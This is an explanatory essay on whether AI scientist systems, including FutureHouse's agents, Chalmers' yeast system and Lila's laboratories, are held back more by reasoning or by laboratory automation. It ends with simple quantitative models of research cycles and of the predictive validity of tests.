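# Are AI scientists limited by reasoning or by laboratory automation?

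## What an AI scientist is and what its research loop contains

An AI scientist is a computer system, usually built on a language model, that carries out several steps of scientific research, such as reading the literature, proposing hypotheses, planning experiments and interpreting results. Some work entirely in software, while others send instructions to laboratory machines or produce plans that people carry out in the lab. Researchers have built them for biology, chemistry, materials science and machine learning, and the builders disagree about whether reasoning or experiments hold them back.

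The steps form a cycle called the research loop. A scientist reads the literature, forms a hypothesis, designs and runs an experiment, and analyzes the data. The analysis leads to a revised hypothesis, and the cycle repeats. Tobias and Wahab (2025) describe the scientific method as such a cycle in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*. They add that computers had sped up the analysis and robots had sped up the repetitive handling long before machines had much part in choosing the questions.

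### One turn of the loop

In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) used a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden to investigate ordinary questions in yeast biology, such as whether a given nutrient changes how well the cells cope with a given poison. One test involved caffeine, which slows yeast growth, and the amino acid arginine.

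The first steps were cognitive. The researchers assembled a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast from collections that biologists maintain. A program then used inductive logic programming to find 735 explicit if-then rules in these facts. A statistical model linked the rules to measured amino acid levels in yeast strains that each lacked one gene. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, including one that yeast with less arginine resists caffeine better.

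Language models were used mainly in the next step, experimental design, which is also cognitive. They turned each hypothesis into a machine-readable experiment that the equipment could run. The arginine experiment tested the hypothesis in reverse by adding arginine, which should make caffeine more harmful. The system also chose a second amino acid, alanine, as a control to check that any effect was specific to arginine. People reviewed the proposed experiments for safety.

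The work then moved into the wet lab, where people or machines handle chemicals, cells, tissues or animals. Robots dispensed the liquids, an automated platform grew the cells and tracked their growth, and a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass, measured what had built up inside the cells. People still mixed the stock solutions, prepared reference samples, occasionally carried a plate from one machine to another, and moved files between machines that shared no network.

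Software did the analysis. Arginine alone cut total growth by 2.5% for each millimolar (a unit of concentration) added, and caffeine alone cut it by 53.4%. Together they cut it by 19.0% per millimolar beyond their separate effects, and alanine had a weaker effect, so the hypothesis held. The last step, revision, appears elsewhere in the project. Glutamine was predicted to protect yeast from acetic acid but did not, and the data led to a new hypothesis that a related compound, aminoadipate, would help yeast survive formic acid. In the next experiment, it partly did.

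Someone also had to decide that yeast under stress was worth studying. Ross King, the project's senior researcher, expects people to keep setting priorities and judging wider significance (Wik, 2026, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*).

### Strict and loose definitions

FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, has worked on AI scientists since 2023. Its co-founder Andrew White, a chemical engineer, defines an AI scientist in FutureHouse's *What is an AI Scientist?* as a system that takes a general direction of discovery and produces experimental results, an analysis and a paper on a novel discovery. The work must be good enough to pass peer review in its field. FutureHouse concedes that no system, including its own, has fully met this definition.

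The same organisation nevertheless calls its system Kosmos an AI scientist, and White (2026), in *Automating Scientific Discovery at Scale*, gives Kosmos as his example of one. In the tests he describes, outside research groups supplied the experimental data. The organisation therefore uses the term more loosely than its own strict definition allows, and others use it much more loosely still. FutureHouse points out that, under the loosest usage, a chatbot with a literature search tool would qualify.

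Definitions of an AI scientist differ most in what they require of the experiment. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, requires a system to cover the whole loop but allows the experiment to be physical or computational. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) requires only that results feed back into the next step for its highest level of autonomy, and it gives that level to *The AI Scientist*, a 2024 system that does machine learning research entirely in code. *Embodied Science* (2026) sets a much stricter standard of many complete cycles, including physical execution, over long periods and with little human help. Most demonstrations fall short of that. The difference matters because a program that tests its ideas by running code never has to wait for cells to grow. Its successes are evidence about reasoning and coding, but they don't show how it would do in a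 wet lab. Most of the systems in dispute fall between these extremes, handling several steps of the loop while people or machines run the experiment.

FutureHouse also sorts the automation of science into four layers. The top layer is a human with a quest, such as working out how the brain works. The second is the AI scientist, whose core FutureHouse describes as a loop of building a world model (a running account of how the thing under study works), drawing hypotheses from it, and updating it as new data arrive. The third layer consists of assistants, agents that each do one kind of job, such as searching the literature or analysing data from single cells. The bottom layer consists of tools, which include laboratory experiments as well as predictive models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In this scheme, an AI scientist uses an experiment to get an answer, much as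 it would use a database.

### How a language model uses tools

A language model alone is a poor scientist. *AI for Biologists* (2026) lists the reasons: it draws only on text from before a cutoff date, cannot trace where an answer came from, sometimes produces fluent falsehoods, and cannot run software or act on data. White encountered such falsehoods in 2022, when he tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. He recalls in The Cognitive Revolution's *Automating Scientific Discovery, with Andrew White, Head of Science at Future House* that its recipes for making chemicals looked brilliant, but when he drew the structures and followed the atoms from one step to the next, he found that the chemistry was made up. He had nearly given up on the model, but it became useful once he connected it to outside tools.

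An agent is a language model with tools and a task. A surrounding program gives the model descriptions of the available tools, and the model outputs text that names a tool and the input for it. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model works from. The model then outputs another request or a final answer. White separates the agent, which makes the decisions, from its environment, which contains the tools and tracks the state of the task.

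The agent's abilities depend heavily on that environment. FutureHouse's literature agent, PaperQA, searches for papers and follows their citations. Its data analysis agent writes and runs code on a set of files. Its chemistry agent has access to a robotic laboratory and to software for retrosynthesis, which works backwards from a molecule to the ingredients that could make it. Some designs split the work among several agents. In the Virtual Lab, an agent acting as principal investigator worked with specialist agents to design nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments.

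The model generates commands to instruments the same way it generates any other text. King notes that a false sentence is undesirable, but a wrong command can break equipment, waste scarce material or endanger someone.

### The machines

Laboratory automation means machines that carry out physical laboratory steps, whether or not AI directs them. Most of these machines do one job. A liquid handler follows a programmed script to move measured volumes of liquid between tubes and plates. The plates are plastic trays, about the size of an index card, with hundreds of small wells that can each hold a separate test. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes some with 1,536 wells. Incubators keep cells at the right temperature, and plate readers take optical measurements of each well. If nothing links these machines, a person must carry the plates between them.

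A robot arm can take over carrying samples between instruments. An arm, instruments and scheduling software make up a workcell, which runs a whole procedure. Ginkgo Bioworks builds its workcells from wheeled carts, each with its own arm, so that scientists can program new sequences of steps. Systems for handling and analysing chemicals can cost more than $1 million and may still do only what a person has specified.

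In an autonomous laboratory, or self-driving lab, software also chooses the next experiment based on the last results. The A-Lab at Berkeley works this way on battery materials and other solids. Robots mix powders, bake them and scan the products with X-rays, and an AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next round. When a rack jams at night, everything stops, and a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix it remotely. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

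Tobias and Wahab describe a scheme that grades self-driving laboratories on hardware autonomy and software autonomy. Hardware autonomy ranges from manual experiments to a laboratory where people only restock, reset and maintain the machines. Software autonomy ranges from human planning to programs that set the range of possible experiments and choose from it. A fully autonomous laboratory needs the top score on both, and they know of none that has it. Most self-driving laboratories optimise a process, for example by finding the temperature and ingredients that give the highest yield. Biology has fewer of them than chemistry or materials science, partly because its experiments often take a long time and living cultures are easily contaminated.

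A cloud lab is a central laboratory that runs experiments for remote customers, who submit detailed instructions as code. Technicians do whatever is too hard or not worth the effort to automate, in as standardised a way as they can. Customers give up some oversight, since they cannot easily inspect how the lab handled their samples or work out why a run failed. The customer, which can be an AI scientist, chooses the experiments.

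### From Adam to Kosmos

King and his colleagues commissioned the first robot scientist, Adam, at the end of 2005, according to *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*. Adam formed hypotheses about which genes encode enzymes that biologists knew yeast must have, and tested them by growing yeast strains. The team reported its discoveries in 2009. *Representation of research hypotheses* puts Adam's capacity at about 1,000 new experiments a day, while King, Peter and Courtney write of more than 100 a day, and the two figures may not measure the same thing. A second machine, Eve, followed in 2015 and looked for drugs, including some against malaria. It tested part of a library of compounds, learned which chemical structures tended to work, and used the results to choose the next batch. Both machines reasoned within narrow domains that their builders had laid out. Language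 models loosened that restriction. In 2023 ChemCrow connected one to specialist chemistry software, and Coscientist, from Carnegie Mellon University, combined GPT-4 with web search, code and commands to laboratory equipment. Systems with a wider reach appeared from 2025. Google's AI co-scientist and FutureHouse's Robin propose biomedical hypotheses but depend on people for much of the laboratory work, while Kosmos looks for discoveries in existing data. By 2026 OpenAI had connected an agent to Ginkgo's machines, and the Chalmers group had fitted Eve with language models.

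### What "limited" could mean

The question is whether the output of AI scientists depends more on the quality of their reasoning or on the speed, price and range of the experiments available to them. Builders disagree. Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences told Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries are "intelligence-limited", while Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, told it that most important science happens "in the world of atoms". Both have a commercial stake in the answer, since Lila builds AI for scientific reasoning and Ginkgo sells laboratory automation.

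The answer may also depend on the field. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts mathematics with biomedicine. In mathematics, validation (testing whether a candidate solution holds) costs almost nothing and is often immediate, while in biomedicine each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

"Limited by" is ambiguous. It can refer to the step that takes the most time, the one that costs the most money, the one whose errors cause the most projects to fail, or one that no machine can yet do at all, perhaps because it relies on know-how that nobody has written down. A single project can have a different limit in each sense. The Chalmers system produced 1,933 hypotheses, and Brunnsåker and colleagues report results for nine, which suggests that the laboratory was a constraint. The choice of hypotheses mattered too. Resistance changed in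 the predicted direction, with a control to confirm that the effect was specific, in only three of the nine. Choosing better hypotheses would have raised this hit rate, the share of tested hypotheses that succeed, without adding robots.

Brad Ringeisen, who directs the Innovative Genomics Institute in California, complains of a 90% failure rate in his field. To remedy this, he thinks researchers could either run far more experiments at the same failure rate or build a more precise model of the disease. Faster robotics would not produce such a model, and neither would better reasoning alone.

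The most useful definition of "bottleneck" is the step whose improvement would most increase the output of the whole loop. This is not necessarily the slowest step. For example, yeast takes days to grow no matter how good the robot is, but a laboratory that grows a thousand cultures at once may lose little output to the wait.

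## The arguments for reasoning first and for laboratories first

Sam Rodriques, who founded FutureHouse with White and runs it, has argued at length for working on reasoning before laboratory automation. In March 2025, Duoto asked him in *Meet the Humans Building AI Scientists* what people get wrong about the organisation. He said many assume it concentrates on wet lab automation. He saw opportunities there, but thought the biggest were "on the cognitive side".

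People on both sides of this debate often conflate three claims. The first is that AI is currently better at cognitive work than at laboratory work. The second is that cognitive work is the bottleneck in research. The third, which Rodriques was making, is that cognitive work offers the largest gains, and that depends on both how much a step matters and how far AI can improve it. One of these claims can be true while another is false. An AI might be excellent at reading papers in a field where reading was never the bottleneck. The laboratory might be the bottleneck and still be a poor place to spend money, because nobody knows how to build the robots.

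### Too much to read

In Freethink's 2024 interview *Can we automate science?*, Rodriques says that science has slowed this century partly because there is too much knowledge for anyone to sift. He thinks biology has the most information to integrate, and that many of its inventions never reach patients because researchers struggle to identify the important insights. He has also complained that biomedical papers are hard to summarize and unreliable, both in what they report and in what they leave out.

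This premise bears more directly on the bottleneck than his others. If he is right, the parts of some discoveries are already spread across papers that no single person has read, and a system that reads everything could assemble them without a new experiment. But his complaint about reliability weakens this argument, because such a system would also collect a great many doubtful findings, and somebody would have to run lab experiments to find out which ones hold. Rodriques accepts part of this. He told Freethink that an AI can catch a faulty analysis by redoing it on the original data, but that errors made in the wet lab call for more automation and quality control. He also wants recordings of how scientists talk about their work, since almost none exist to train on.

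The history also doesn't show that the growing number of papers caused progress to slow, even if his impression that it slowed is right.

### Hypotheses that fit no grid

Older AI methods can already choose experiments when a researcher can list the options in advance. In Bayesian optimisation, for example, a program fits a statistical model to the results so far. It uses the model to predict the result of each untried combination of settings and to estimate how uncertain each prediction is, then picks the combination that looks most worth trying. This works well for temperatures and concentrations, but not for a hypothesis such as "this disease starts in a different organ from the one it damages", which isn't a setting the program can vary.

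Rodriques calls the second kind of space poorly structured, and he expects the revolution to come from language models because they can work in it. This is his best argument for large gains, since machines could not work in such spaces before. It is less useful for identifying the bottleneck, because people have always been able to think up hypotheses in ordinary language, and it isn't obvious that they had too few hypotheses.

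His answer relies partly on generating many ideas. In 2024 he conceded that language models weren't yet very good at coming up with ideas. But he guessed that if a model could produce 100,000 of them, they might have included Einstein's idea that the speed of light is the same for every observer, and that the model could then have worked out which idea was right. Most of the difficulty is in that last step. A physicist can do much of the sorting on paper, by checking ideas against known results. A biologist with 100,000 hypotheses about a disease can discard those that contradict published data, but has to test the rest in experiments. Rodriques describes experiments as the "oracle" of science. He is wary of replacing them with a simulated wet lab, because an AI trained on one would learn the simulator.

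In Latent Space's podcast *Automating Science* (2026), one of the hosts raised a version of this objection with White, pointing out that hypotheses in biology are easy to produce and that a company that spends a hundredth of its money on each test cannot afford many misses. White replied that AI can filter hypotheses against the literature and existing data, such as the genetic and medical records in biobanks, before anyone tests them in the laboratory. The case for reasoning therefore depends heavily on how well AI does this filtering.

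### One-off experiments

Rodriques explains his doubts about laboratory robots by comparing experiments to making cars. A company that wants 100,000 identical cars builds an assembly line of specialised robots, but someone making one car for the first time rents or buys a machine shop. He thinks basic discovery is nearly all machine-shop work, in which a graduate student does each experiment once. An assembly line is useless for that, since even a new wheel size means replacing some of the robots. The exception is high-throughput work, where he expects AI to be better than people at keeping track of dozens of experimental conditions.

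The argument gives reason to expect smaller gains from production-line automation, but experiments could still be the bottleneck. If machines can't help with one-off experiments, those experiments will stay slow and limit research for longer.

Ginkgo's Jason Kelly agrees with the description but rejects the conclusion. According to Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, he sees the problem to solve as "high-mix, low-volume" automation, which means running many different procedures a few times each. Ginkgo is trying to solve it with reprogrammable carts. Lila Sciences has made a similar choice. In Latent Space's *The Lab of the Future Should Feel Like a Data Center*, Lila's leaders put flexibility ahead of throughput and leave people to do whatever isn't worth automating.

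It is unclear how flexible laboratory automation can be. Eve is a modest example of flexibility. Wik notes that it was designed for drug discovery, and it now runs the Chalmers yeast experiments. The subject has changed, but the work still consists of growing yeast and measuring it. An experiment that needs a mouse would require a bigger change. FutureHouse has looked at humanoid robots because a machine with a roughly human shape could in principle use the equipment that people already use.

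### Eyes and hands

Rodriques thinks that running a wet lab with robots is ultimately a sensing problem. Biologists spend a lot of time tilting tubes towards the light to see what is in them, which is hard for a robot with a camera. Robots' hands are also a problem. In 2024 he hoped that robots would be able to handle pipettes and move plates into a centrifuge within five years, but he thought a robot that could pick up a mouse, anaesthetise it and inject its tail vein was much further off.

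He finds it unsurprising that AI would match human thinking before robots match human perception and movement, because evolution has been refining animals' senses and movements for about 500 million years, while human-style cognition is a few million years old. Roboticists use the name Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, for the general observation that what people find effortless is often hardest for machines.

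How long ago an ability evolved is only a loose guide to how hard it is to automate, though, because a laboratory machine doesn't have to copy a biologist's eye. A mass spectrometer identifies molecules that are invisible to the eye, and a plate reader avoids the tilting problem by using wells of a standard shape. Rodriques's own example of an undetected fault is also ambiguous. A broken gasket in his laboratory once leached a chemical into the cell cultures and interfered with the results. A robot might well have missed the fault, but the people in the laboratory also missed it for a time.

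Two other sources give better evidence than evolution does. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that research on robot manipulation mostly uses rigid, opaque objects, whereas laboratories are full of transparent containers and liquids that robots must handle precisely. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports on a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers used AI heavily but that it helped them less in the laboratory.

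So the claim that AI is currently better at cognitive work looks sound. Those who argue for laboratories first can fully accept it, because the better AI gets at thinking, the less likely thinking is to remain the bottleneck. Rodriques told Freethink that AI would be very good at generating hypotheses and analysing data long before it could do wet lab work. Until then, any research that needs an experiment would move only as fast as people could do the lab work.

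### White and the laboratory in the loop

White kept laboratory robotics out of FutureHouse's mission mostly for practical reasons. He told The Cognitive Revolution in late 2024 that he was "pretty bearish" on it. He said that many companies had failed trying to automate the physical world, and that FutureHouse could take on only so many grand challenges. If somebody else solved the problem, he would happily buy the robots. FutureHouse already used ordinary robot arms and liquid handlers.

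This argument concerns where one small organisation should put its effort, and it is consistent with the view that experiments hold biology back, which White more or less held at the time. He described biology as a field driven by measurement and doubted that any model, however intelligent, could cure cancer by reasoning alone. In his view, models could raise the hit rate or cut the number of experiments, but only laboratory measurement worked every time.

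By January 2026 White was more explicit. When a host of the Latent Space podcast suggested that laboratory work was the constraint on science, he agreed. He said a far better model might propose a slightly cleverer first experiment, but at some point you need information that only a measurement can give. He also said that in biology the best 1% of people at guessing an experiment's outcome do about as well as the best quarter. If so, extra intelligence helps little at that step.

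The bottleneck White named was "something silly" rather than robotics: knowing which reagents the laboratory has in stock and how long the others will take to arrive. Software could help a lot with that. White also no longer thought that an AI scientist must have an automated laboratory. The AI can email a contract research organisation (a company that runs experiments for hire), or tell a person what to do and watch a video of the result.

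He still sees a cognitive frontier in taste, the ability to tell an exciting result from a boring one. FutureHouse tried to teach taste by asking people which of two hypotheses they preferred. People paid attention to tone, detail and whether the experiment was feasible, but not much to how the world would change if the hypothesis were true. Better thinking could therefore still bring large gains, but more in choosing questions than in predicting answers.

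### Cheap conjectures, slow tests

Google DeepMind builds AI scientists, but its essay *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of its researchers and engineers, concludes that "the lab sets the pace" for much of science. The essay divides scientific work into having ideas, searching for the best candidate solution, and validation. The philosopher Karl Popper held that science advances by conjectures and refutations. According to the essay, AI has made conjectures abundant and fairly cheap, but refuting them still takes slow, costly physical work.

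The search step needs no laboratory as long as a computer can score the candidates. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, writes many candidate algorithms, scores them, keeps the best and produces new ones from those. If the candidates are catalysts, someone still has to make the highest-scoring material and measure it to find out whether it works. Mathematics and computer science are the main fields that don't need this physical test, because a computer can check a formal proof. Even there, Thang Luong, who led the work on DeepMind's proof-writing system Aletheia, expects AI to produce results faster than people can review them, which he calls "proof indigestion".

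DeepMind doesn't think robots will simply remove the laboratory bottleneck. Automated laboratories are expensive, at an early stage and suited to only some fields, and cells still need time to grow.

The argument's weak point is its use of the word "ideas". The essay concedes that most scientists already had plenty of ideas and that the challenge was knowing which to pursue. Choosing among them is a cognitive problem, and adding many new hypotheses makes it harder. In one of the essay's examples, the drugs an expert chose for liver scarring showed no benefit in human liver cells, while two of the AI's choices showed some. More laboratory capacity would have let researchers test the expert's choices sooner, but those drugs would still have failed.

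Connor Coley, a chemical engineer at MIT, has written software to plan chemical syntheses and built machines to carry them out. In *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, Coley (2026) says that the bottleneck in finding useful molecules is making and testing them, "not a lack of ideas". Some molecules take months or years to synthesise. He calls the distance between a design and a tested substance the "execution gap". He compares AI-generated recipes to the classroom exercise in which children write instructions for a robot to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich and always leave something out.

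Coley sees limits in existing automation. He describes the best autonomous laboratories as "fenced-in explorers" that work quickly and reliably within a space someone has defined, but can form only hypotheses that their equipment can test. He would judge them by how much faster they learn rather than by how many experiments they run.

However, much of the execution gap Coley describes is cognitive. Handling sticky powders and viscous liquids requires better robots, but a recipe that leaves out necessary steps is a planning failure, and an ambiguous result needs someone or something to interpret it. Coley also reports that the molecules AI ranks highest often disappoint once chemists have made them, which is a fault in the design. His essay makes a strong case that chemistry has enough ideas, but a weaker one that it has enough good judgement about them.

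### Grants, mice and paperwork

A third view is that other delays set the limit, rather than reasoning or robots. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the biologist Ran Blekhman lists those in biomedical research: a grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, if it succeeds at all, recruiting people for a clinical study takes years, and breeding mouse colonies takes many months. Ethics committees, biosafety officers, university lawyers and peer reviewers all add to the wait. If reading and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project, as he supposes, making them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

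Blekhman's best example is a start-up called Capable, which announced that it could go from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its platform, drug design, used AI directly. Capable got its speed by building its own animal facility, securing approval for its protocols in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that institutions have to change, and that deciding on grants within four weeks would do more than making analysis ten times faster.

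Blekhman's 5% is an illustration, not a measurement. The bigger problem is that he counts time rather than discoveries. A project built on a wrong hypothesis takes about as long as one built on a right hypothesis, so choosing better hypotheses could lead to more discoveries without shortening any project. His list is also as much an argument against robots as against reasoning, since a liquid handler can't speed up an ethics review.

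One commenter on the essay suggests that whenever an AI ranks candidates for a laboratory test, researchers should include two or three that it ranked low, to find out how much the choice of candidates matters. If those succeed as often as the top ones, the ranking has added nothing.

In medicine, the dispute extends to clinical trials. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei speculated that trials might take a year with better-designed drugs. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, calls this flawed and says that a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier to progress. Patel's remark and Teslo's reply can both be true, because better reasoning could spare patients and companies many failed trials without making the remaining trials much shorter.

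Rodriques is closer to this camp than his interviews on discovery suggest. In Hard Fork's *Where Is All the A.I.-Driven Scientific Progress?* (2025), he named clinical trials and experimental validation as the main bottlenecks to cures. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether the goal is a new finding or a new medicine.

### The laboratory as a teacher

Lila Sciences has a different reason for building laboratories. Its technology chief, Andrew Beam, thinks intelligence limits most great discoveries, as Rodriques might, but he also thinks the intelligence has to come from experiments. In *Scaling Autonomous Science to Build Scientific Superintelligence* (2026), Beam argues that developers have largely used up the internet text that language models learned from, and that better models need a new supply of data, which experiments can produce without end.

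The mechanism is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. This needs a verifier, which marks each answer right or wrong. Answers in mathematics and coding are easy to verify, which helps explain why AI has advanced so fast there. Most of science lacks an easy check, and Lila Sciences' *LILA’s ADVANCED AI* presents the company's automated laboratories as the missing verifier.

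If Lila is right, the choice between reasoning and laboratories is partly false, because experiments done today improve the reasoning of later models. This depends on whether lessons from one kind of experiment carry over to another. Lila says that what its model learned about small drug-like molecules helped it with porous materials for capturing carbon. The company also says it has built up more than 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text or data that models process) of scientific reasoning. That figure is hard to interpret, because a single experiment can generate a great deal of text about hypotheses, designs and interpretations. The number of independent results would be a better measure of how much the model has learned from experiments.

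Speed is also a constraint. Beam admits that nobody can make the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, work faster. Some measurements can be sped up, and a Lila team rebuilt one, of how materials take up gas, to run about 2,500 times faster. Asked which bottlenecks they would remove if they could, Beam and his colleague Rafa Gómez-Bombarelli named two computational ones: the mismatch between physics simulations and reality, and the small share of their chips' capacity that reinforcement learning uses.

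### Building both together

Zhang and colleagues take the middle position that cognitive AI and embodied AI (AI that perceives and acts through a physical body) must develop together. They think AI scientists are largely confined to virtual environments, while automated laboratories follow fixed workflows that can't adapt to a new hypothesis. Their proposed laboratory has three layers. A foundation model (a large general-purpose model) reasons about the science, agents turn its hypotheses into schedules and instructions, and robots carry out the instructions and send the results back to the layers above.

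Zhang and colleagues grade such laboratories from level 0, where machines run fixed scripts, to level 3, where the whole system keeps learning and outperforms human experts in some fields. A level 2 laboratory would complete the research loop with little supervision and match a trained researcher in familiar areas. It would rehearse procedures in a simulated laboratory before using real equipment. Rodriques's worry about learning the simulator applies here, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that procedures which work in simulation often fail on real machines. They also acknowledge that such laboratories may draw money towards fields that are easy to automate.

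They argue persuasively that full automation needs both reasoning and laboratory automation, but it's less clear that anyone has to build the two together. An AI scientist can email a contract laboratory to run its experiments, which requires no robotics research, though the results may take weeks. Tight integration matters most when experiments are quick, because the delay between rounds is then a large part of the total time. Zitnik instead emphasizes methods that can learn from the sparse, late and noisy results of biomedical tests. A faster robot can reduce the delay, but the system still has to work out what a noisy result means.

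### Views and products

Like Kelly and Beam, most people who hold these positions have a commercial stake in them. Rodriques and White now also run Edison Scientific, which they spun out of FutureHouse to sell AI agents for research (Rodriques and White, 2025, *Announcing Edison Scientific*). Lila owns both models and laboratories and believes that each improves the other. In its essay, DeepMind asks governments to pay for access to agents and for laboratory capacity. Even the laboratory funding would help a maker of agents, since cheaply generated hypotheses are worth more when they are also cheap to test.

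That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show who is right. Beliefs also shape companies. White, for example, had judged laboratory robotics a bad bet before Edison existed. And since nearly everyone in this debate has a stake, discounting for self-interest lowers confidence in all sides without favouring any of them.

Remarks at odds with a speaker's business deserve more weight. White was selling an AI scientist when he said that a smarter model would make little difference to the first experiment. Lila has rooms full of robots but insists that it isn't an automation company.

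## A model of faster thinking, faster experiments and better choices

Blekhman's calculation, in which a hundredfold speed-up of reading and hypothesis-making barely shortens a project, applies Amdahl's law. The computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed the idea in 1967 to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. If a part takes up a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. With Blekhman's figures, f is 0.05 and s is 100, so the project runs about 1.05 times faster, and even infinitely fast thinking would barely increase that.

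The law assumes a fixed amount of work. That assumption suits a computer program, which does the same calculations on any processor, but it suits research less well because most experiments fail and a well-chosen one can make several others unnecessary. A model of the research loop therefore needs to include the chance of success as well as the time each step takes.

### Shorter cycles and fewer cycles

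Suppose a team goes round the loop until one of its hypotheses succeeds. Each cycle takes t months of thinking (reading, choosing a hypothesis, designing the experiment and analysing the data) and b months at the bench, and has a probability p of succeeding. If p is the same every time, the team needs 1/p cycles on average, just as someone rolling a die needs six rolls on average to get a six. So:

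expected time to success = (t + b) / p

The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. The team starts with one month of thinking, two months of lab work and a one-in-ten chance of success.

| Change | t (months) | b (months) | p | Expected time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 0.10 | 30 |
| Thinking 20 times faster | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 | 20.5 |
| Bench 20 times faster | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 11 |
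| Better choices | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 12 |
| Faster thinking and better choices | 0.05 | 2 | 0.25 | 8.2 |

If AI scientists offered only speed, lab automation would be the better investment, since bench work takes up two-thirds of each cycle. But reasoning can reduce the number of cycles. Raising p to 0.25 saves almost as much time as shortening each cycle by making bench work 20 times faster, and it needs no robots.

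Much therefore depends on how an AI changes the hit rate, p. An AI scientist that thought 20 times faster would save as much time as the faster bench if it also raised the hit rate from 10% to about 19%. If careless choices lowered the hit rate below about 7%, the team would finish later than without the AI.

Which improvement helps most depends on the field. In mathematics, the time per experiment, b, is often close to zero, so a method can work even if p, the chance that each attempt succeeds, is tiny. Zitnik notes that programs that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved results on problems that had been open for decades. If each experiment takes a year because mice have to age, thinking 20 times faster cuts the expected time only from 130 months to about 120, while raising p to 0.25 cuts it to 52.

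A simulation suggests how much choosing experiments better could help. In *DrugGym*, simulated drug discovery programmes with a budget of 200 molecules succeeded 7% of the time when no model scored the molecules first. When a model scored 20 molecules for every one tested, 73% succeeded on the same budget. The gain depends on scores that track the molecules' true quality, which only a simulation can guarantee. Real values of p are also hard to estimate. The Chalmers yeast system had three clear successes in nine tests, which is statistically compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 7% to 70%.

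### Where the formula breaks down

The formula treats the attempts as independent, but a good research team learns from its failures, so p should rise as the project goes on. Faster experiments would then help more than the table suggests, because the team would also learn sooner.

Failures can also share a cause. Suppose all of a team's hypotheses rest on one idea about a disease, and the idea has an even chance of being right. If it's right, each test has a 20% chance of success, and if it's wrong, none can succeed. The first test still has a 10% chance, as in the table, but half of such teams will never succeed, however fast their robots are. After ten failures in a row, the chance that the idea is right falls to about 10%, and the team would probably do best to abandon it.

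The formula also assumes that the team runs one experiment at a time. If automation lets it test ten independent hypotheses at once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65% per round, and the expected time falls from 30 months to 4.6, with no improvement in speed or judgement. The team runs about 15 tests on average instead of 10. This is the best case for laboratory automation, and it applies wherever tests are cheap enough to run in bulk.

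Thinking and bench work can overlap too. If researchers plan the next experiment while the current one runs, each cycle takes only as long as the slower step, which is two months in the illustration. The expected total is then 20 months, and faster thinking saves no time. Overlap works less well when the next experiment depends on the result of the current one.

Costs aren't constant either. Setting up a robot for a new protocol takes skilled labour, which is worthwhile only if the laboratory repeats the protocol often enough. Bench time also includes waiting as well as handling. If six weeks of the two months are spent waiting for cells to grow, a robot that handles them 20 times faster reduces the expected time to about 25 months, rather than the 11 months expected if all bench time were 20 times shorter.

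The most serious assumption is that the team can tell when it has succeeded. In drug discovery, a laboratory success usually means that a compound worked in cells or mice, but most such compounds later fail in people.

### Better tests or more tests

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, tried to explain why drug discovery had become so much less efficient. The inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though the tools improved enormously over much of that period. During the 1980s and 1990s, for example, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year increased perhaps 800-fold. Scannell and Bosley propose that predictive validity fell, meaning that results in laboratory models became worse at predicting the results that matter, such as benefit in patients.

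In the model, each candidate has a score on a laboratory test, Y, and a true worth, R, which researchers learn only much later. Both follow bell curves, and the correlation between them is the test's predictive validity. At 0 the test is useless, and at 1 it ranks the candidates perfectly. Researchers take forward the candidates whose test score is above a threshold, and a candidate counts as good if its true worth is above a second threshold. Screening more candidates allows a stricter first threshold. For example, a team that needs one candidate and screens a thousand can take the top 0.1%.

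The result they care about is the positive predictive value, the share of chosen candidates that really are good:

positive predictive value = P(Y and R are both above their thresholds) / P(Y is above its threshold)

They found that a rise of 0.1 in the correlation often improves this share more than screening ten times as many candidates, and can sometimes improve it more than screening a hundred times as many. For example, suppose one candidate in 100 is good and the test has a correlation of 0.3 with the truth. By the formula, a candidate in the top 0.1% then has about an 8% chance of being good. Screening ten times as many candidates, and so taking the top 0.01%, raises the chance to 12%, and screening a hundred times as many raises it to 15%. Improving the correlation to 0.4, with no extra screening, raises it to 14%. When a test is poor, an extreme score mostly reflects errors in the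 test, so selecting even more extreme scores adds little.

More screening does help a lot when the test is already good and good candidates are very rare. So the model isn't an argument against automation, but it does suggest improving the test first. Several mediocre tests can't easily replace a good one. In one example, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 found one good candidate for every 14 screened. Three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6, found one for every 70, and a larger share of the candidates they passed were bad.

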